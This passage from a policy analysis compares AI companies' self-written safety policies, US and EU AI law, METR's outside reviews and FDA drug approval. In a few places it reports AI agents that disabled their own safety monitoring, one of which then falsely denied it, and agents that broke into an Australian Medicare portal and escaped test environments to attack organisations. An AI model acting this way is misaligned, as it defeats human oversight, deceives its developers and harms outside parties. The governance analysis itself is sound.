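The companies disclose more about who makes decisions under their deployment policies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts assess the danger from Anthropic's models and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release.

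They share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other developers already create.

The trust is the closest thing to an outside approver in Anthropic's policy. Since April 2026 it has been able to order an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its consent to choose the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial stake in Anthropic, and those people can't have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. But reviewers only comment, and the trust is part of the company's own structure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares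 to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a model meets the policy's rules, also propose changes to those rules. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. The officer also resolves questions about how to interpret the policy.

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously. The company promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The review checks compliance, as San Francisco's does, and deliberately excludes the quality of the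 decisions. The policy sets no penalty for the company, so any penalty would have to come from a law such as California's.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, also leaves approval to bodies inside the company.

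### From a promise to pause to public goals

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as the research centre GovAI recalls in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Keeping this promise could have been very expensive. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. In the current policy, the company separates its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It hopes other developers will adopt the recommendations, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

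Anthropic gives a serious reason. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company hadn't yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. An outside approver might well have accepted Anthropic's argument, but the company would have had to make it, and answer the people who had relied on the promise, before dropping the promise.

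Anthropic has kept part of its commitment to delay. If it is about to develop a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also match competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all developers of such models can make that argument. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions apply.

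Anthropic also narrowed a security standard called ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying it to a model. According to the revision history in Anthropic (2026), the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals seeking help with weapons would more likely use prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. This may be right, but when an organisation lowers a requirement a week before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had good technical reasons or couldn't comply in time.

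### Evidence on whether companies comply

The best-known scored study covers promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, which are related to their own policies but simpler. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on eight commitments, using a detailed scoring guide that gave credit for what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

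The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

In the terms of San Francisco's audit, Wang and colleagues tested whether the reports were informative, not whether anyone followed the policy. A company that guarded its weights well would get zero if it published nothing about doing so, and a company could score highly for a good description of practices it didn't follow. OpenAI's 83% therefore doesn't measure how many of its promises it kept. It is even weaker evidence of compliance with the Preparedness Framework, which Wang and colleagues weren't grading.

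For evidence on a company's own policy, the most specific source is a confession. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found four shortfalls:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing how well models work independently, without changing the policy first.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the tests could have understated what the model can do.
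- In one area, its tests weren't designed to show that the model was still a specified distance from a danger threshold.

Anthropic judged that each of these shortfalls added at most minimal risk to its models. That is easy to believe of a three-day delay. The third shortfall is more worrying because weak tests could make a dangerous model look safe, and the company was relying on its own judgement that this hadn't happened.

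Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the old interval had made staff rush. It also dropped the fixed distance from the threshold, which its methods couldn't measure reliably. San Francisco also made its surveillance reports less frequent, but that change required a vote by the Board of Supervisors.

The company now also sets itself dated goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic pays members of the public to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. One of the roadmap's goals was to build the company's own method for finding jailbreaks, which would match or beat everything these participants found against its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

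Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this goal as complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The company had compared an automated system with the results of public competitions on biological weapons held between April and September. This promise was much easier to test than most promises in police use policies, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

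### Anthropic's research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met one of the most important thresholds in its deployment policy, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, every other danger in the policy could arrive sooner, perhaps before the safeguards are ready.

It can be met in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, or for the company to expect it to. In that case, automated research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

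Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. This is a stricter threshold than doubling what each researcher gets done, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

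Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version excludes cases in which progress is steady or slowing down, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's August risk report covers 15 July, a week after that revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture self-reinforcing progress, and steady progress is not self-reinforcing, though the timing of the revision looks convenient. Four months later, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met.

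It did so in a document for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November 2026 | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

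The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares to the public must by law tell investors about important risks, and this duty seems to have led Anthropic to disclose a safety decision that its own policy hadn't yet required it to explain. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

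A company that acts on what it expects can act sooner than one that waits for proof, because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind them is already finished. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, especially a forecast they haven't seen.

Anthropic's policy didn't then require it to stop or slow down. The policy lists work that the company plans to do at this point:

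- Run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems.
- Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's inner workings.
- Get better than the public at finding jailbreaks.
- Report on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

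The security projects had already started by April, and Anthropic had already met its jailbreak goal in October. The 2023 policy, by contrast, required a pause if a model passed a capability level without adequate safeguards.

The outside review depends on how Anthropic interprets its own rules. The section on external review requires one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions hide something important. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. But the company declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Read literally, the section might not yet apply to any existing model. In its list of plans, Anthropic promises a review without these conditions, so the two parts of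 the policy aren't fully consistent.

New York's police also read the POST Act's disparate impact requirement literally, until the city council rewrote it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the company's Responsible Scaling Policy means and can also propose changes to its wording.

### How quickly outsiders hear about failures

OpenAI has published accounts of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The accounts therefore often appeared months after the incidents.

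The organisations affected could also wait a long time to be told. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That is a delay of at least 63 days. San Francisco's police have 60 days to report an emergency use of surveillance technology, even though they are reporting on their own equipment rather than a break-in to someone else's system.

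OpenAI may not have noticed the breach for part of the delay. That would call for better monitoring, whereas a decision to wait would call for a reporting deadline. The Australian prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but the incident was unacceptable. A government that hears about a breach three months late can't check what else the intruder reached while the evidence is fresh, or decide for itself how serious the effects are.

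OpenAI can disclose problems much faster. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such an embarrassing account and admitting that it had no satisfying explanation. But outsiders can't tell how complete its list of cases is, and the same is true of San Francisco's emergency reports.

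### The companies' reasons for writing their own rules

The developers know their models best. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers built and how they tested them. The details are also hard to fix in advance. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in its policy because the most accurate ones changed too often even for its own board to approve beforehand, and a city council would have much less chance of keeping up.

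This is a strong argument for letting companies draft the policies, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. For now, it describes external review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

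Another advantage of self-written policies is speed. Anthropic published five versions of its deployment policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Seattle's council took two years to approve plate readers after its working group had finished assessing them, and New York took more than four years to correct the wording of the POST Act. A delay like that would be dangerous if an AI company discovered a new way its models could be misused.

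The freedom to revise can also make a policy more ambitious. A company that can't change or drop a target will probably choose one it is sure to meet, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach its jailbreak goal. Definitions also improve with use. Anthropic found its research threshold hard to define, and keeping a flawed definition could have led to the wrong response or none.

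These advantages apply mostly to changes that tighten or repair a rule. A company that finds a new danger must be able to add a safeguard the same day, and an approval system could allow that. Removing a safeguard or a promise is usually less urgent. None of Anthropic's explanations for its five versions describes an emergency, and the largest change, dropping the promise to pause, responded to a situation that hadn't yet arisen.

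OpenAI's latest use policy and Anthropic's 2025 revision of its own both took effect about a month after the companies announced them. An outside body could have reviewed the changes in that time without delaying them. Anthropic promises no such interval for its deployment policy and can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

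## Publication duties and independent review in AI law

No law in force in California, New York or the European Union requires an AI company to get outside approval before it adopts or changes its deployment policy. California and New York only require companies to publish a policy and follow it. The EU is stricter about some AI products, a few of which will need a certificate from an outside assessor. The European Commission can also investigate and fine the developers of large models.

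### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It is milder than SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits.

*SB 53* requires a "large frontier developer" (a frontier developer that earns more than $500 million a year) to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may not learn of a change until a month after the company made it.

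The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A company violates the law if it fails to publish a framework or fails to follow it. Employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but other people can't sue over a violation. Under SB 53, the residents and advocates who took cities to court could only have reported their findings to the Attorney General.

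No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. New York's police made much the same argument about their robot dog. When an organisation writes its own rule, any vagueness works in its favour, and SB 53 doesn't let anyone send the text back for clarification.

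The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people's lives are in immediate danger. But a model that escapes its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to qualifying, because the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

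New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

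| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who oversees it | Attorney General, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
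| Who approves the framework | Nobody | Nobody |

The amendments cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and set a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party review of the safety plan among the bill's four basic requirements. The final law requires developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so a company could comply by writing that it involved none.

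New York's new office can write rules as well as enforce the law, so it might be able to require more detail from companies, whereas New York City's Inspector General could only recommend that the police provide it. The office could also read the frameworks regularly, and companies that expect a knowledgeable reader have a reason to write more carefully. But the office hasn't begun enforcing the law, so there is no evidence yet from either state on whether a publish-and-follow law changes what companies do.

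### Self-assessment and certificates in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including ranking job applicants, grading exams and helping police assess evidence. Most of these systems will go through internal control, in which the company that makes the system, called the provider, checks its own quality procedures and technical documents against the Act. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies and can put it on the market. Nobody outside the company has to read the documents before the system goes on the market, but authorities can ask for them later.

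The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. It examines the provider's documents and quality procedures, can ask for further tests, and issues or refuses a certificate. This is full outside approval, but of a product rather than a company's general policy.

Only a minority of high-risk systems need assessment by a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use one unless they have fully applied the EU's technical standards, in which case they can choose internal control. AI inside a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices, is assessed under that product's existing procedure. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs a certificate, a public authority acts as the notified body.

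This means a company could certify its own software for predicting whether a suspect will reoffend, while a maker of face recognition might need a certificate from an outside body. Errors in either can do serious harm. San Jose's risk tiers depend on how the city will use a tool, whereas the EU's choice between the two routes depends mostly on the type of technology and whether standards exist.

Certificates expire after at most four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the provider must then apply for renewal. Approvals under the ACLU's model bill don't expire. A public body that uses a high-risk system must usually also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the result. That assessment resembles a city's impact report, but the public body doesn't have to wait for approval.

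These high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. So there are no figures on how often notified bodies refuse an AI system under the Act, or how often self-assessments are wrong.

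### The Commission's powers over large models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The developers don't need a certificate or a vote before releasing a model.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

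Its first big test concerns AI agents that escaped their testing environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether any victims were based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

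The Commission may not be able to punish what happened, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and these incidents show that a model can harm outsiders during that time. If the exemption covers all such testing, the Commission's authority begins only after some of the risk has passed. San Diego's exemption for police analysis software such as Nova left a similar gap.

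### What METR found at Anthropic

The most revealing outside reviews so far have been voluntary. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's work several times. In May 2026 it concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, questions and framing. An advisory board could raise similar objections to a police impact report, but METR also had its own research on why surveys like this give unreliable answers.

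Three later reviews had quite different terms.

| Review, 2026 | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of tests | Review and edit | Not known; METR approved the final text |
| October: misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
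| November: the pace of AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) sets out the terms of the first review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the second review as relatively lightweight and say they expect different terms in future. The terms changed with a programme that Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's.

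The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try unreleased models itself.

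METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. The main public evidence is that a combined score from many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

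The assessment also showed how a company can publish an accurate statement that gives readers the wrong impression. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

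A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic had some reason for this wording, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Only someone who had seen both versions could point out the difference, and under a publish-and-follow law the public sees only one.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's assessment may have influenced Anthropic's declaration to investors five days later, though the company had already been preparing investors for it.

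### The cost of the redactions

METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing.

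Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

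Deeper access seems to have made this problem worse. In October, METR's reviewers had only a written report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November they had internal data, much of it commercially sensitive, and the public saw less of the basis for their conclusions. A company that shows reviewers more will usually have more it wants to keep confidential.

A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full text. New York's police can similarly withhold a product's name from the public but not from the Department of Investigation. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. That would let elected officials check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the data, although secrets can also leak from a legislature.

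METR also depends on companies for access. It says it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, and that it gives technical help to the European AI Office. A reviewer that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it reviews. METR's criticism of two risk reports suggests it hasn't been timid, but a company can decline to invite a reviewer it expects to be harsh.

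### Audits with defined access

Several proposals would settle in advance how much an auditor can see. Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) compare kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with "black-box" access can only type requests and read the answers, while one with "white-box" access can also examine and modify the model's inner workings, which makes some hidden faults much easier to find. The auditor may also need the company's training data, internal documents and earlier test results, because a model's behaviour in a few weeks of testing doesn't show how the company has handled problems.

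*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. The top two levels are meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and would need continuous checks with methods that don't fully exist yet.

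METR's November assessment probably falls between levels 1 and 2 on that scale. METR saw a great deal of internal data, but it studied one subject, and Anthropic could refuse its requests. Grades would make such limits easier to understand. An "independent audit" could mean ten days of testing or a year of access to a company's records, and most readers can't tell which from the company's announcement.

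A grade describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, not what the auditor found or whether the company acted on the findings. In Seattle, auditors could inspect the transportation department's logs, yet the same problems recurred for several years. A law would also need to set a pass mark or require the company to respond to findings by a certain date.

Auditors also need to be independent. In its October announcement, Anthropic required evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, meets the equity condition. Another, the consulting firm Accenture, also partners with Anthropic to sell AI services. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic, but a law might reasonably bar auditors from selling their clients' products.

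### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), published in June, he wrote that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. In September he called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. His November essay outlined a federal law with five parts:

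- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory, with access like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would pace development at the frontier, with power to block risky training.

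The last part would be the most important change, because a developer could no longer make the final decision about training alone. It would go further than a city ordinance in one respect, since the government could stop a company from making a tool, whereas a council reviews the use of one that already exists. However, Amodei opposes a general pause, so training would presumably continue unless the government objected. That is weaker than a surveillance ordinance, which requires approval first.

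Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days. Even that longer delay holds only if companies don't make up the time elsewhere, for example by preparing more experiments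 while they wait.

A waiting period is also useful only if somebody acts on what reviewers find during it. Seattle's working group had several weeks to review the police plate readers and produced detailed advice, which the council mostly didn't follow. Evaluators inside a laboratory could examine a new model thoroughly in 60 days, but if they found a problem on day 59, the law would need to let someone extend the wait.

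In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the US doesn't have much of a lead over China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get one. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

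### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is an industry shaping or controlling the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan an example of it. In September he had already presented alarm about AI as a political ploy by the biggest companies, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want rules to secure their position and keep out competitors.

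People who favour regulation share some of this concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that the government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead might well favour a rule that keeps every competitor in its current position.

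The plan's details only partly support this charge. Embedded evaluators and audits would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which favours the large one. A law could reduce this effect by exempting smaller companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. If the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, however, as in Anthropic's version, it slows the leader while competitors catch up.

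Amodei also asks for two things that a company writing rules only to protect itself from competitors and lawsuits would have little reason to want. He wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. And he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect a company from being sued for harm, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

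Investors didn't seem to expect much harm to Anthropic's business. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. Investors may have expected the plan to help Anthropic, or expected Congress to ignore it.

Capture could also happen after a law passes. An AI regulator would have to hire from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for AI companies or hope to. It could end up as close to those companies as San Francisco's advisory board is to the city's departments. Rejecting Amodei's plan wouldn't solve that problem, because the companies already write their own rules.

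### Drug approval as a comparison

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must first show in clinical trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA won't approve the drug if the evidence is inconclusive.

Leonard Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, followed 302 applications for new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them, or 50%, on first submission. It approved another 71 after the companies applied again, which brought the total to 222, or 73.5%. The other 80 had not won approval by the end of the study.

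That last figure isn't quite a refusal rate as defined for the cities, because some companies gave up after a first rejection and others might have succeeded later. But the contrast is still large. Seattle's council refused none of the 12 police proposals counted earlier, and San Diego's, even in its strictest review, refused about 4%.

The applications the FDA receives are no worse than those the councils receive. Most experimental drugs fail in trials, so companies seek approval only for those that have survived years of testing. The agency's reviewers are specialists who can reanalyse data on individual patients instead of relying on the company's summary. They also judge each drug against a legal standard of evidence, while a councillor can approve a camera simply because it seems useful.

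Many first rejections led to better evidence rather than a permanent ban. Some companies hadn't settled on the right dose or had measured something that didn't clearly matter to patients. Safety problems were about equally common among drugs that were later approved and those that never were, but reviewers had found problems with effectiveness in 76% of the drugs that never won approval, compared with 39% of those approved later.

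This strictness made patients wait for drugs that could have helped them. For drugs approved on a later attempt, the median delay after the first rejection was 435 days. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within a few months in 2026, so a delay that long could easily last longer than a model remains the company's best.

The FDA's main drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, 37 of them (74%) in the first round. That percentage covers only approved drugs, so it can't show whether the FDA now refuses fewer applications. The comparable figure from the older study is 68% (151 of the 222 drugs eventually approved), not 50%.

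## Which findings from the cities apply to AI laboratories

A finding from the cities applies to AI laboratories only if its cause is also present in them. New York's police wrote vague policies because the law let them, and an AI company under a similar law could easily do the same. San Francisco's backlog of missing policies came partly from a pandemic, which has no bearing on AI.

### Drafting and review

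New York's police described their tools more specifically once the law required it. Companies that write their own safety frameworks are as free to be vague as the police were before the law, and OpenAI has already defended a release by arguing that its own wording was ambiguous. This finding should therefore apply to laboratories, perhaps more strongly, because companies keep secrets from competitors as well as from people who might misuse their models.

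Unlike police departments, AI companies have a reason to write specific policies, because their customers can go elsewhere. A hospital choosing a model, for example, can demand details about privacy and pick another company if it doesn't get them. But customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. Someone who appears in a customer's video has no contract to negotiate, and is likely to learn the relevant facts only if a law requires the company to disclose them.

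City boards gave useful advice when they had the documents and someone who could understand them. The need for access applies almost unchanged to AI laboratories. AI evaluators often have the expertise but not the documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

It's less clear that AI companies would ignore advice as often as councils do. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This kind of advice is easy to follow because a developer can usually fix a fault and still sell the model. Seattle's council, by contrast, rejected advice to make the police delete license plate data sooner. Laboratories would probably also resist advice that required them to give up a product or their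 lead over a competitor.

### The decision and the default rule

Councils refuse very few proposals. Seattle's council, for example, has approved all five groups of reports listed on the city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*. But the councils' record is a poor guide to what an AI regulator would do. Councillors are elected generalists, and a body of specialists might behave more like the drug regulator, which turns down many first applications.

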